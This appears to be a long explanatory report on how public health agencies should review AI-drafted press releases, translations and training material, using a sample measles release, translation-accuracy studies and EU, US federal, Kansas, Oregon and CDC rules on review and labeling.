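| "About 1 in 5 people who get measles" go into the hospital | CDC's figure is for unvaccinated people who get measles | Matching the claim and checking its denominator | "About 1 in 5 unvaccinated people who get measles end up in the hospital." |
| "Babies under 12 months are too young for the vaccine" | The state changed its recommendation for this county three days ago | Checking that guidance is current and local | "Babies aged 6 to 11 months who live in Alder County should have an early dose now. They will still need the two usual doses after their first birthday." |
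| The quotation from Dr. Marsh | Dr. Marsh never said it | Asking the speaker | Dr. Marsh approves the words or supplies her own, or the quotation comes out |
| Nothing about pregnancy | CDC lists pregnant women among the groups at higher risk | Going back to the list | "Pregnant women also have a higher risk of complications. They should not have the MMR vaccine while pregnant, and should call a doctor right away after contact with someone who has measles." |

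The wrong denominator is probably the least harmful of the four errors. In CDC's November 5 figures, 96% of people with measles were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status, so that group is nearly the same as all patients. Restoring the word "unvaccinated" makes the sentence match its source, but the source's figure looks high for this year. Of 5,182 patients, 562 (11%) went into the hospital. Even if all 562 were unvaccinated or had an unknown status, the share hospitalized in that group would be about 11%. Wider testing that picks up milder cases might explain some of the difference. The reviewer could reasonably replace the general figure with this year's counts and their date, so that any reporter can recompute the percentage.

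The outdated sentence about babies would do more harm, because a parent of an eight-month-old who read it would stay at home. A reviewer could also easily approve it, because the routine schedule on CDC's page starts at 12 months and would seem to support it if they looked no further.

The corrected release now mentions an early dose near the claim that two doses are 97% effective, so parents may wrongly apply that figure to their baby. HealthDay's *Boosters And Zero Doses* (2026) describes a review by the University of Minnesota's Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy, which found the early dose 58% effective before 9 months of age and 83% effective from 9 to 11 months. The release doesn't have to include these numbers, but it should make clear that the 97% refers to two doses on the usual schedule. The reviewer has to match every correction to a source, just like the other claims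 in the draft.

The draft's most serious error is omitting the warning about pregnancy. It told the other three of CDC's four higher-risk groups to ask their doctor about protection, so a pregnant reader could conclude that her risk was ordinary. Hindustan Times' *US and Mexico lose long-standing measles elimination status* (2026) reports that dozens of pregnant women tested positive in Pennsylvania's 2026 outbreak, and that one of those who died had recently given birth. Pregnant readers also need different advice, because CDC's *Measles-Mumps-Rubella (MMR) Vaccine* rules out the vaccine during pregnancy.

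Speed also matters for a pregnant woman who is not immune to measles, because CDC recommends giving her immune globulin, an injection of antibodies, only within six days of contact with the virus.

### Quotations in press releases

Press officers often write a quotation for an official, who then changes or approves it. A model can also write the draft. The quotation becomes genuine if the official reads the exact words and agrees to them, preferably in writing. If an editor later shortens it, the official needs to approve the new wording. People outside the agency, such as a parent or a local pediatrician, have not agreed to this practice, so their quotations should start from a recording or notes.

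In April 2026, The New York Times published a quotation that nobody had checked with the speaker or against a recording. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* recounts how the paper's Canada bureau chief quoted Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". The article appeared on April 14, and the paper corrected it on May 1. In a note reproduced by Willison (2026), the editors explained that the remark was an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views that the tool had "rendered as a quotation". They wrote that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned, and they replaced the remark with words from a speech Poilievre had given.

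If the summary was fair, the false quotation sounded like Poilievre, and an editor who asked whether he might have said it would have answered yes. Only searching for the words in a transcript or recording, or calling his office, could show that he hadn't. Health officials' quotations are more uniform than politicians', so an invented one is even harder to recognize by its sound. But the official usually works in the same building as the press officer, who can check the quotation with her in a few minutes.

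Dr. Marsh's approval of her quotation establishes only that the words are hers. If the quotation contained the figure of 1 in 5, the reviewer would still have to check that it was true, as with any other claim, even though correcting the boss is less comfortable than correcting a model.

### Plain-language rewrites

A plain-language rewrite starts from a text that somebody has already checked, so the reviewer needs to check whether the rewrite keeps the original meaning. RTI, a US research institute, asked ChatGPT to rewrite web pages, technical reports and manuscripts in plain language for people with low literacy, the general public and health care providers. RTI's staff scored the rewrites for reading level, accuracy and tone. They found that ChatGPT lowered the reading level and kept the original meaning across the materials, but concluded that the edits still needed human review for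 consistency, accuracy and language that suits the audience.

This is mildly reassuring, since it does not support the idea that rewriting usually distorts a text. But RTI's account of the test gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how many accuracy problems its staff found or how serious they were. A rewrite can also keep the main message but lose an exception, and omissions were the main reason the AI-written osteoporosis texts fell short of the guidelines.

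Leaving out a word or two can change the meaning of health advice. CDC suggests talking to a health care provider about MMR vaccination before becoming pregnant. "Pregnant? Ask your doctor about the MMR vaccine" is shorter and friendlier, but it drops "before" and points readers toward a vaccine they should not get during pregnancy. CDC also tells people who suspect measles to call ahead so that the clinic can keep them away from other patients. "See a doctor right away" is easier to read, but it could send an infectious person into a full waiting room.

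The reviewer should check the rewrite against the original to find claims that the model added, then check the original against the rewrite to find conditions that it left out. Before the second check, it helps to mark words such as "before", "only", "unless" and "may" in the original. Translations need the same two checks.

### Training material

An error in a training slide deck can stay in use for years, while one in a press release may last a few days, and people who learn from the deck repeat its mistakes at work. RTI has experimented with AI-generated images for step-by-step health care training scenarios. A realistic picture of a nurse doing the wrong thing could be quite persuasive, and RTI has not reported how accurate its scenarios were.

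Answer keys deserve the closest check. Suppose an AI-written quiz for clinic staff asks what to offer a four-month-old baby who had contact with measles yesterday, and the key reads "MMR vaccine, because fewer than 72 hours have passed". The 72-hour limit is real, but the Texas health department lists immune globulin for babies under 6 months, who are too young even for an early dose (Texas DSHS, 2025). For an eight-month-old, the vaccine would be preferred but immune globulin would also be acceptable, so a multiple-choice question that offered both would have two defensible answers.

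The reviewer should use the protocol to answer every question before she looks at the answer key. Reading the key first makes it too easy to follow its reasoning and agree. She should also check that the options marked wrong are wrong, because learners remember those too.

The reviewer must also check calculations in the material. CDC advises measles patients to isolate for four days after the rash begins, counting the day it begins as day 0. A patient whose rash appears on Monday therefore isolates through Friday. A scenario that counts Monday as day 1 ends the isolation on Thursday. If 30 nurses learn that method and each advises two patients, 60 people could return to work or school a day early.

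Training material should carry the title and date of the protocol it is based on, so that the next person to teach the course can check whether the protocol has changed. If it has, the slides need correcting, and the staff who took the earlier course need to be told, because they are still following the old version.

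## What must review cover besides factual accuracy?

A reviewer can match every claim in the Alder County measles release to a source and still approve a harmful text. If the press officer adds, correctly, that 11 of the 14 patients attend the same church, that may lead neighbors to blame the congregation for the outbreak. The release could instead say, "Anyone who attended the 10 a.m. service at Grace Church on November 15 may have been exposed." This still names the church, because people who were there need to know, but leaves out how many of the patients worship there.

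*AI in Action*, a September 2025 webinar from the Public Health Communications Collaborative, gave communicators a rubric of six checks. Two cover evidence and sign-off by a named person. A factually correct draft can fail any of the other four: fit to the audience, access for people who read other languages, openness about the use of AI, and a "harm check" for effects on real communities. The reviewer also has to consider privacy, which the rubric leaves out but another speaker's slides listed as a core principle.

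### Bias and stigma

A harm check is easier with specific questions. In *The Health Communications Assessment Checklist*, Ofrane, Canada and Birnbaum (2026) describe a one-page list of 14 questions they developed at Montclair State University. They drew on a framework from the firm CommunicateHealth and on CDC's guiding principles for equity in communication. The questions cover whether a message is clear, relatable, actionable and inclusive, and prompt reviewers to think about their own assumptions.

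An invented post about smoking shows what reviewing the four areas can add to a fact check: "Smokers who light up at home put their children at risk. Mom and Dad, ask your family doctor about nicotine patches this week." The health claim is correct, and the advice is reasonable.

- Clear: the post passes, since the words are short and it makes one request.
- Relatable: a parent who has already tried to quit three times will probably take the first sentence as an accusation and scroll on. Ofrane and colleagues recommend checking the tone against the audience's emotional state.
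- Actionable: a reader without a family doctor can't follow the advice. The number of a free quitline would fix this.
- Inclusive: "Mom and Dad" leaves out a grandmother who is raising the child. The paper also recommends neutral, person-first terms, so "people who smoke" is better than "smokers".

The researchers tried the checklist with 55 graduate students in three classes during the 2024–2025 academic year. Groups of students first used it to critique posts that ChatGPT had written for an imaginary neighborhood campaign against smoking, which their instructors showed them. Each student then had the free version of ChatGPT-4o write posts for another campaign and assessed them. In the 49 survey responses, many students said they had used their own background to find bias. One Haitian immigrant wrote that she could "just feel when messaging feels off". Students had more trouble working out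 how to fix bias than noticing it, and a few wanted the checklist to include fact-checking.

The survey shows that students liked the exercise and thought they had learned from it. It doesn't show that the checklist helped them find more bias, because the researchers didn't count what students found or compare them with a class that worked without the checklist. The students also relied on their own backgrounds, and about three-quarters of the respondents were people of color. A health department whose staff all share one background could answer the same 14 questions and miss much of what these students saw. Ofrane and colleagues expect the questions to help such reviewers look beyond their own experience, which is plausible but untested.

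Wyatt and Randall argue in *Centering Justice in Health Professions Education by Owning Limitations of Anti-Bias Checklists* that checklists for bias in teaching material will do little, if anything, to reform a curriculum or improve students' lives. But a checklist is probably good enough for the much smaller job of getting a press officer to replace the word "smokers" and add a phone number.

### Whether the audience will take it seriously

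A message can be accurate and respectful and still sound ridiculous to the people it is for. Sun, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Designing AI-Generated Vaping Awareness Materials With Adolescents and Young Adults*, tested this in Queensland, Australia. In January 2024, they used ChatGPT-4 to write messages and the image generator Midjourney to make pictures, then combined the two with Canva's bulk tool. They accepted the first result each time and produced 120 items with very little human input.

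Ten adolescents aged 13 to 20, in two focus groups, sorted the items into effective and ineffective piles and explained their choices. They rejected many because the picture did not fit the words, including one that looked like an advertisement about driving. Some pictures showed vapes the participants had never seen anyone use. They also disliked the wording. One said it "sounds like my parents", and another comment was that a message resembled a middle-aged woman's Facebook post.

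For the second round, the researchers switched to another LLM, Claude 3 Opus, gave it examples to follow, revised its text repeatedly, and matched words to pictures by hand. They interviewed nine new people aged 18 to 25 about 25 revised items. Nobody complained about mismatched pictures or strange vapes this time, but the language still bothered some of them. A 24-year-old man thought "ur" and a joke about a "clingy ex" sounded like an older person trying too hard. The researcher who guided the revision was 25, so being the right age did not guarantee that the slang would sound natural.

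Another participant took a long time to recognize a wallet in one picture, because she and her friends pay by phone. The interviews also led the team to change an advertisement that gave the cost of vaping as $25 a week. The new version showed the concert tickets and flights to Europe that the money could buy.

The two rounds used different people, ages and methods, so comparing them can't prove that the revisions caused the improvement. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone vaped less. Image generators have improved since 2024, so strange-looking vapes may be less of a problem now. But a better generator could still draw well-made images that don't fit the audience, such as a wallet for people who don't carry one.

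Audience feedback can conflict with accuracy. Some participants disliked a statement that the long-term effects of vaping are not fully known, because it seemed to give people permission to keep vaping. Others thought definite claims about harm were scaremongering. An agency shouldn't delete an accurate "may" just to strengthen the message. It can keep the uncertainty about long-term effects and lead with a well-established harm, such as addiction, which also suits participants' preference for messages about immediate consequences.

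### Translations that change the meaning

In January 2021, the Virginia Department of Health's website told English readers that the COVID-19 vaccine was "not required". The Spanish version, produced by Google Translate, read "la vacuna no es necesaria" ("the vaccine is not necessary"), according to WRIC's *Translation on Virginia Department of Health's website*, a local television report. Medscape's *Lost in Translation* (2021) quotes slightly different wording, "will not be required for Virginians" and "no sera necesario", but describes the same error. Students at George Mason University noticed the mistake, and their professor alerted the department.

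The department initially defended the translation. Its communications director told WRIC that many Spanish speakers understood it as intended, to mean that nobody would force them to get vaccinated. She may well have been right, but some readers could conclude that they did not need the vaccine at all, at a time when Latinos in Virginia were catching COVID-19 at alarming rates. The department's later version said that the vaccine "no será obligatoria" (will not be mandatory) and recommended getting it. The recommendation probably helped as much as the new adjective, because it made clear what the department wanted people to do.

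MultiLingual's *Google Translate Causes Vaccine Mishap* relays a journalist's finding that the department translated critical COVID-19 information mainly through Google Translate and three marketing agencies whose websites did not list translation as a service. A month after the error, Graham reported in *VDH caught using Google Translate for Spanish version of COVID-19 page again* that the state's new vaccine registration site also relied on Google Translate.

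The Virginia Department of Health has since built a better system for important documents. Its *Language Access Resource Guide* (2025) describes a translation manager, a library of translated documents and a price list for outside translators. But according to a notice on the department's website, the site uses Google Translate and the department does not accept responsibility for the translation's accuracy. That disclaimer is little help to a reader who can't compare the translation with the English.

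Machine translation into Spanish now looks much safer. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5 translated 100 sets of instructions. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified interpreters gave the translations average scores between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5. They flagged only one translation, for its term for "concussion", and later accepted the term as a regional variant. The study did not compare the translations with human ones.

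Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, using 34 sets of instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital, divided into 148 sections. Professional translators scored each section without knowing whether a person or a machine had translated it. The table gives the share of sections with an error that could affect a patient's care.

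| Language | Machine translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

In the paper's examples of errors, "feeding tube" became "test tube", and a warning about changes in sensation after surgery became a warning about "changes in poetry". A reader might notice that "poetry" makes no sense and ask a nurse what it meant. A translation that left out the instruction to take rescue medication was more dangerous, because nothing in the remaining text looked wrong.

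These figures do not measure LLMs, because the hospital used a program built specifically for translation, which it had preferred to an LLM in a small preliminary test. *Beyond translation*, a review, cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4 translated more than 90% of sentences into Spanish and Chinese without an error that could affect understanding, and about 89% into Russian. At 90%, a 20-sentence leaflet would still have two sentences with such errors on average.

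In the newest large comparison, machine translation did poorly in many less common languages. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's and Microsoft's translation services and several LLMs, including GPT-5.4, on pandemic text in 36 languages. A translation counted as usable if it passed thresholds on two automatic scores, which compare its wording with a human translation. All the major world languages passed. Among the languages that aid organizations had prioritized, only Khmer and Lingala passed in translation from English. The languages that failed include Pashto, Dari and Amharic, which are among the 12 languages that Virginia's health department most often translates into.

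A good translation can score low on these measures because it uses different words. The test also used small, cheap Gemini and Claude models, so a stronger model might pass in a few more languages. Quality can also drop when a company updates its service. Google's Somali-to-English score fell by 20 points between 2023 and 2025 before recovering in 2026, so a department shouldn't rely on an old test.

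Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*. They had four LLMs translate 22 documents, half of them CDC vaccine statements, into eight languages and back into English, then used software to score how close the result was in meaning to the original. Haitian Creole and Tagalog did about as well as Spanish. But they acknowledge that such software can miss a reversal like "take" and "do not take", and that their results can't justify relaxing human review. The software would probably also have missed Virginia's error, since "not required" and "not necessary" mean nearly the same thing in English. The models may also have seen the vaccine statements and their official translations in training, since both are public, though shuffling the sentences made no significant difference in most cases.

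LLMs may also make different errors from older programs. In *OpenWHO* (2025), an automated evaluation of health texts in eight languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer mistranslations than an older translation model but slightly more omissions.

A translation can also be too formal. In *PPI in LifeMap-QUEST*, Gujarati speakers reviewed ChatGPT's translations for videos about a clinical study and found some badly translated medical terms and businesslike phrasing that ordinary Gujarati speakers would struggle to follow. Sometimes the original material does not suit the new readers. In its Clear Communication Index, a scoring tool for health materials, CDC advises agencies to create and score a translated version separately if its audience differs from the English version's.

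Whatever the law requires, someone who reads the language should compare every health translation with the original before release. If nobody at a department can read Pashto, a short, professionally translated notice with a phone number for an interpreter is better than a long notice that nobody there can check.

### Private data in the prompt

A privacy breach can happen before there is a draft to review. If the Alder County press officer pastes a list of the 14 patients into a chatbot and asks for a summary, the patients' details go to an outside company. Reviewers won't notice the breach if the release contains only totals. Deleting the names first is not enough, because in a small county a description like "a seven-year-old at Alder Elementary whose family came back from abroad on November 2" still identifies the child to many people at the school.

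The person writing the prompt therefore has to do this check, and the safest approach is to leave out anything the draft doesn't need. The press officer can give the model totals, or have it write "[number] children" and fill in the figure herself. The department should also decide which accounts staff may use. Carreras Tartak and colleagues removed identifying details from their data and ran their translations in a system their hospital had approved for patient data. Free personal accounts, which some UK public health specialists use for work, lack that protection. An approved account is much safer, but staff still have no reason to paste in a whole patient list.

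The reviewer should also check the draft for identifying details. For example, "a pregnant teacher in her thirties" may be enough to identify one of 14 patients.

### Pictures of people who do not exist

The University of Florida's Center for Public Interest Communications, which studies communication for social change, refuses to use AI-generated photographs or spokespersons. It explains in *Our Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that its work is "grounded in real people, real communities". The rule is easy to follow, but it may be too strict for a health department. An AI-generated patient has no privacy to protect, and stock photographs also show models who have nothing to do with the story.

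I would be wrong to treat all such pictures alike, however: what matters is whether readers will take the picture as evidence.

Reviewers should also check whether readers will take a generated image as medical information or as a real person's endorsement. A generated family on a flyer about flu clinic hours is only decorative, but a parent may compare a generated measles rash with her child's skin, and a generated "Alder County mother" who recommends the vaccine is endorsing it as a person who doesn't exist. Departments should use real photographs, with consent, for both the rash and the mother, or a drawing of the rash that a clinician has checked.

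The reviewer must also check who appears in the pictures and what they are doing. Sun and colleagues warn that image and text models learn mostly from Western, English-language material and may exclude or misrepresent other groups. If every patient in a tuberculosis leaflet looks foreign and every doctor looks white, the leaflet stigmatizes people even if none of its words are offensive. Staff can easily miss this pattern when they approve pictures one at a time, so someone should review the whole set together.

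### Should the agency label the text?

Labeling text as AI-assisted may make readers trust good advice less, even though it seems the honest thing to do. Sun and colleagues waited until the end of each session to tell participants that AI had made the vaping materials, because earlier research had found that disclosure can reduce a message's credibility and engagement. They cite two 2024 papers, one on AI-generated messages and the other on advertising for good causes, but give no sample sizes or effect sizes. The labeling experiments that Naito cites had similar results.

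An AI label probably reduces trust somewhat, but a health department needs to know by how much and whether that changes what people do. If a label on a boil-water notice to 10,000 households made 5% of them ignore it, 500 more households would drink unsafe water. A small study would miss an effect of that size. To reliably detect a fall from 80% to 75% in the share of people who intend to boil their water, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group. They should also put a real health department's name on the notice, since readers may care less about AI when they know who is responsible.

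The main argument for labeling all AI-assisted work is candor. Readers may want to know how an agency produced its advice, and they will probably be angrier if they find out from a reporter. A universal rule also spares staff from deciding each time whether AI's contribution was large enough to mention. The Florida center labels its AI-assisted publications even after a senior colleague has reviewed and edited them, and its AI policy names the models used to prepare it.

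The case for labeling only unreviewed text is that readers can act on the label. Someone who sees "No one has checked this translation" has a reason to call before relying on it. A "Prepared with AI" label on a release that an epidemiologist has checked line by line doesn't help readers in this way, and may put them off correct advice. If agencies use AI for most of their writing, a label required on all AI-assisted text will also appear on nearly everything, and people will stop noticing it.

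Public health communicators haven't agreed on when to disclose AI use. In PHCC's webinar, the rubric recommended disclosing AI assistance "when material", while another speaker's slides said to declare AI use clearly.

Labeling only unreviewed text is the better policy for written material, provided that the rest is properly reviewed. If a specialist had only 90 seconds for each post, leaving off the label would imply a check that barely took place. The agency should also explain on its website how it uses AI, answer honestly when anyone asks, and label realistic AI-generated pictures even after review, because the people shown in them are still invented. Some places have laws requiring labels, which override this policy.

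### Which checks need someone from the audience

An expert can do the privacy check alone, since it depends on knowing what the data could reveal. She can also decide on a label, compare a rash with a clinical photograph, and replace terms that a style guide lists as stigmatizing. A professional translator can find mistranslations and omissions without help from the audience.

But an expert can only guess whether a message sounds condescending, whether a picture looks like the reader's life, or whether a family can afford to follow the advice. A department should ask members of the audience. PHCC's webinar recommended audience testing before launch. Testing need not cost much. Sun and colleagues' interviews averaged 28 minutes, and each participant received a gift card worth 30 Australian dollars.

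The Florida center forbids asking a chatbot to simulate the audience, citing research that this can exaggerate a group's characteristics. The simulated skeptic that Wells proposes can still suggest objections, but its answers don't count as community feedback.

One real reader isn't enough either. The young Australians disagreed about whether the cost of vaping would persuade anyone, and Virginia's Spanish sentence made sense to some readers but misled others. Asking several people what they think the text recommends works better than asking whether they like it. If one of five Spanish speakers had answered, "It says I don't need the vaccine", the department would have known which word to change.

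A department has no time to test a notice during an emergency such as unsafe drinking water. It can test its boil-water and heat notices in each language beforehand, leaving blanks for the place, date and telephone number, so that staff then only have to check those details.

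## What do laws and agency policies require of the reviewer?

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required agencies to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if someone has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. In the United States, most of what a health department is expected to do comes from state policies and nonbinding advice, though one binding federal rule covers machine translation.

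### When a European agency must label a text

The duty falls on the organization that uses the AI system, not on the press officer who typed the prompt. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission wrote them to help the national authorities that will enforce the Act.

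Article 50(4) applies to text that is available to a large, open-ended group of people, communicates facts, knowledge or opinions, and deals with a matter of public interest. The Commission counts public health as such a matter. One of its examples is a weather service's AI-written post about a storm and the precautions to take, which is very similar to a heat advisory. Training slides for an agency's own staff fall outside the article because the agency doesn't publish them, so the article is a poor guide to which texts need checking.

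An agency must meet two conditions to publish without a label. The first is human review or editorial control. The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance, including at least fact-checking, by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment. Editorial control means that an editor, or someone in a similar position, can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds and uses that power.

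The Commission also says that a spelling check, a cursory approval, an automated review, or an editorial policy that exists only on paper doesn't count as human review. An automated verifier can therefore help a reviewer but can't replace her, however accurate it becomes. The guidelines don't specify how many claims she must check or whether she must open the sources. A specialist who matches each claim to a passage in a source would easily meet the requirement. It is less clear whether a communications editor would meet it if she knows little epidemiology and phones an expert about the two figures that look odd.

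The second condition is that a person or organization holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The agency can hold this responsibility itself, so it does not have to name an individual official, but it should post contact details where readers can easily find them.

An agency also loses the exception if AI makes any substantive change to the text after sign-off. If staff use AI to modify, add to or rephrase the approved text, the result counts as AI-generated again.

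### What the code of practice adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on June 10, describes how to meet these duties. The Commission says that signing is voluntary and that the code adds no obligations to the Act. Media organizations that sign can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories, which could include health agencies, commit to having a policy for review or editorial control before publication. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describe the organization's staff and procedures for review. It can be scaled to the organization's size and resources.

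Signatories to the code do not have to document each review. This spares small agencies some paperwork, but it leaves them with little evidence if a resident complains that nobody read a particular release. The European Commission doesn't accept an agency's policy alone as evidence of review. The code lets signatories keep fuller records, and an agency would be wise to log the reviewer's name, the version and the time for each text. An agency that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, and the Commission expects authorities to ask such agencies for more information. Fines can reach €15 million, or €750,000 for the EU's own bodies, such as the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control.

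### Applying the test to a press release

Suppose a regional health agency in Portugal uses a model to draft a press release about measles. An epidemiologist checks the facts against national guidance, the communications director approves the text, and the agency's website lists the communications director's office as the responsible contact. The agency can publish the release without an AI label. It would need the label if nobody had checked the facts and the director had approved the release in a batch of 40 after glancing at the headlines.

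The press officer then has the model cut the approved release to a 40-word post. The post could easily lose the advice to phone before visiting a clinic, so it needs another check or a label. The same applies to a machine translation into Ukrainian. The Commission gives a translation reviewed by a person as an example of text that qualifies for the exception. If AI only corrects a comma, the substance stays the same and the text needs neither a new check nor a label.

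The exception covers only text. If the release includes an AI-generated picture of the agency's real clinic that readers would take for a photograph, the picture needs a label even if reviewers approved it.

Article 50(4) doesn't require review. Under this article, an agency could publish a measles notice that nobody had read, as long as it put "AI" next to the headline. Labels probably reduce trust somewhat, which gives agencies an incentive to avoid them by reviewing drafts, but only to do the least that counts as review. The label also does little to help a reader who needs the right bleach dose. According to the code, labels show where content came from, not whether people can trust it.

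### The American rule on machine translation

A US regulation, 45 CFR 92.201, goes further than the EU by requiring human review, though only of machine translations. Covered organizations must have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text is critical to someone's rights, benefits or meaningful access to services, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

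The rule was still in force on July 20, 2026, according to *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* in the eCFR, the federal government's online copy of its regulations. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the gender identity provisions of the 2024 regulation that contains the rule. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the remaining protections, including those against national origin discrimination, which are the usual legal basis for language access.

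A measles notice clearly meets the second test, because a wrong age could lead a parent to skip a dose. It is less clear whether the rule covers the notice. The National Health Law Program (2025), a legal advocacy group, says the rule covers virtually all entities operating in the health care system. A county vaccination clinic that receives federal money is very likely one of them. A press office does not treat patients, but the rule also protects people whom a health program is likely to affect directly. A department should assume that its health notices are covered, since people reading them in Spanish need the correct age either way.

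In December 2024, HHS sent organizations a letter about these duties. According to Mondaq's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations For Language Accessibility*, an employee doesn't become a qualified translator just by saying she speaks a language well. She must be proficient in both languages and able to translate specialized terms accurately and impartially. HHS wrote that a translator should review critical documents "as soon as practicable" and that machine translations of less important documents should carry a warning about errors. The regulation has no such wording about timing, so a department shouldn't treat the letter as permission to publish first and check later. A general disclaimer like the one on Virginia's website would not replace review of a critical text.

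The translator's job is to compare the translation with the English. If the English version of the Alder County release still said that babies under 12 months were too young for the vaccine, an accurate Spanish version would repeat the error, and the county would still have complied with the translation rule. The expert therefore has to finish checking the English before the translator starts.

### Two state policies

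Kansas and Oregon have administrative policies, not statutes, that bind the staff of state executive agencies. Those agencies include the state health departments but not county ones.

The Kansas Information Technology Executive Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) took effect on May 19. Knowledgeable staff must review AI output for accuracy, appropriateness, privacy, neutrality and security before anyone uses it. If AI text goes into an official work product, staff must review and approve it as if a person had written it. This sensibly keeps AI drafts in the ordinary clearance process, but that process may not include looking up every reference, since few editors needed to check whether a colleague had invented a journal article.

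Kansas allows periodic monitoring instead where "real-time review is not feasible". That suits a chatbot that answers questions overnight. But the policy doesn't define "feasible", so a press office with 40 posts to review and only one specialist could also use the exception. The office would then move from human-in-the-loop review to human-on-the-loop oversight when its reviewers were most overloaded.

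Kansas and the EU also treat labels differently. A Kansas agency must attribute an official communication to the AI application if AI "substantially" generated it, even after human review. A lightly edited release therefore needs attribution, but one that staff have largely rewritten may not, and each agency has to decide what counts as "substantially" generated. Another clause exempts internal use of AI from public disclosure.

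*Updated Interim Generative AI Access and Usage Guidance* (Woods, 2025), a memo from Oregon's chief information officer, bars state employees from using any AI output without human review and from issuing an official statement that consists entirely of AI output. Its table of recommended uses lists supervisor approval for press releases. Before release, a qualified person whose seniority matches the importance of the content must vet the text.

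Agencies can reasonably use seniority to decide who signs off on a draft, but it is a poor way to choose who checks the facts. An immunization nurse is more likely than the health director to know that the advice for babies changed three days ago. Woods also makes users responsible for the content they produce with AI, while agency directors must make sure that employees follow the guidance.

Oregon also forbids staff to use generative AI to "provide legal or medical advice". If this covers advice to the general public, a state health department could not use AI to draft a sentence recommending an early measles vaccine. It seems more likely that Woods meant advice to individuals, but the memo doesn't define the term, so the department would have to ask.

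### CDC's principles and its warning signs

CDC adapted its principles for generative AI from its internal guidance and says they are "not requirements" for state, tribal, local and territorial agencies. The principles include reviewing every output, making a person accountable for the final product, and checking that the text is free of plagiarism and acknowledges its limits and uncertainties. CDC also recommends disclosing AI use in public-facing products and significant internal ones. Unlike the EU, it makes no exception for text that someone has reviewed.

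CDC cites three sources on the need for oversight, including defined oversight processes for higher-risk uses. One of them is the White House memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum applies to federal agencies, including CDC, but a county doesn't come under it by following CDC's advice.

The more useful part of CDC's guide is a list of conditions under which an agency is not ready for generative AI:

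- It has no clear governance structure.
- It has not resolved its legal or privacy concerns.
- It lacks the capacity for human review and verification.
- It has no training in place.
- Its leaders do not support the project, or key offices such as legal and communications are not involved.
- It has no safeguards for high-risk uses.
- It has too little time to develop prompts, validate the output and get an expert review.

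Most policies are written as if the agency has enough reviewers, but CDC treats a shortage as a reason to wait. A director can estimate how much review time is needed before buying anything. If a careful check takes 45 minutes, 60 drafts a month will take 45 hours, which is more than a week of one specialist's time. If the department's only epidemiologist can spare 10 hours a month, she can check 13 drafts. The department should then publish fewer texts or limit AI to material that other staff are qualified to check.

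The last condition is harder to apply in an emergency. A county that needs a press release about heat by noon may have too little time for expert review, but it would have the same problem if a person wrote the draft. AI might even help if it finishes the draft an hour sooner and the specialist gets that hour for review.

### The Kansas Health Institute template

CDC refers agencies that want to write their own policy to a template from the Kansas Health Institute, a nonprofit research organization. *Developing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies for Public Health Organizations* (Lin, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) draws on city and state policies, a literature review and comments from 14 reviewers. CDC funded the work but does not necessarily endorse its contents. The template has no legal force, but a department can adopt its provisions and make them binding on its staff.

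The slides for a February 2025 webinar, *Developing AI Policies for Public Health Organizations*, present four sample provisions on human oversight.

The first is a form of tiered review, which matches the depth of review to the harm an error could do. The user alone oversees low-risk tasks, while higher-risk tasks go through the organization's established quality assurance process. The user's review is enough for a post about parking at a flu clinic. But the user is often the person who wrote the prompt and wants to finish the job, and if they mistakenly rate a high-risk text as low-risk, no second person sees it. A department should write down which texts are high-risk instead of leaving each user to decide. Boil-water notices, drug doses and vaccine ages would be obvious candidates.

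The second provision prohibits fully automated decisions, especially on who qualifies for services or benefits. It matters a great deal for a benefits office but little for press releases, unless an agency lets software publish them without approval.

The third requires a process for investigating errors that includes a fair assessment of accountability. The fourth protects employees who raise concerns about misuse of AI or biased output. Few policies on AI drafting include similar provisions, which could help reviewers more than another instruction to be careful. For example, a specialist who gets 90 seconds to review each post needs a safe way to report that limit before an error appears, and anyone investigating an error should also ask who set it.

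The template's section on bias also requires users to fact-check AI content "through multiple sources". This helps if the sources are independent. For local guidance, one current page from the state health department is better than three national pages copied from the same outdated schedule.

Lin and colleagues illustrate oversight with a hypothetical case in which AI compares state laws on medical marijuana and misses important legal differences. They propose training, state-specific prompts and continuing expert review. Such prompts would probably help, but only someone who knows the laws can tell whether the AI still misses important differences.

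### How the requirements compare

The table lists binding law first, then rules for state employees, and finally voluntary codes and advice.

| Source | Force | Who reviews | What they check | What the agency records | Does anyone measure whether review works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4), as the Commission reads it | Binding law with non-binding guidelines | A person with relevant knowledge, or an editor who can reject the text | Substance, including facts | Public contact details for whoever is responsible | No |
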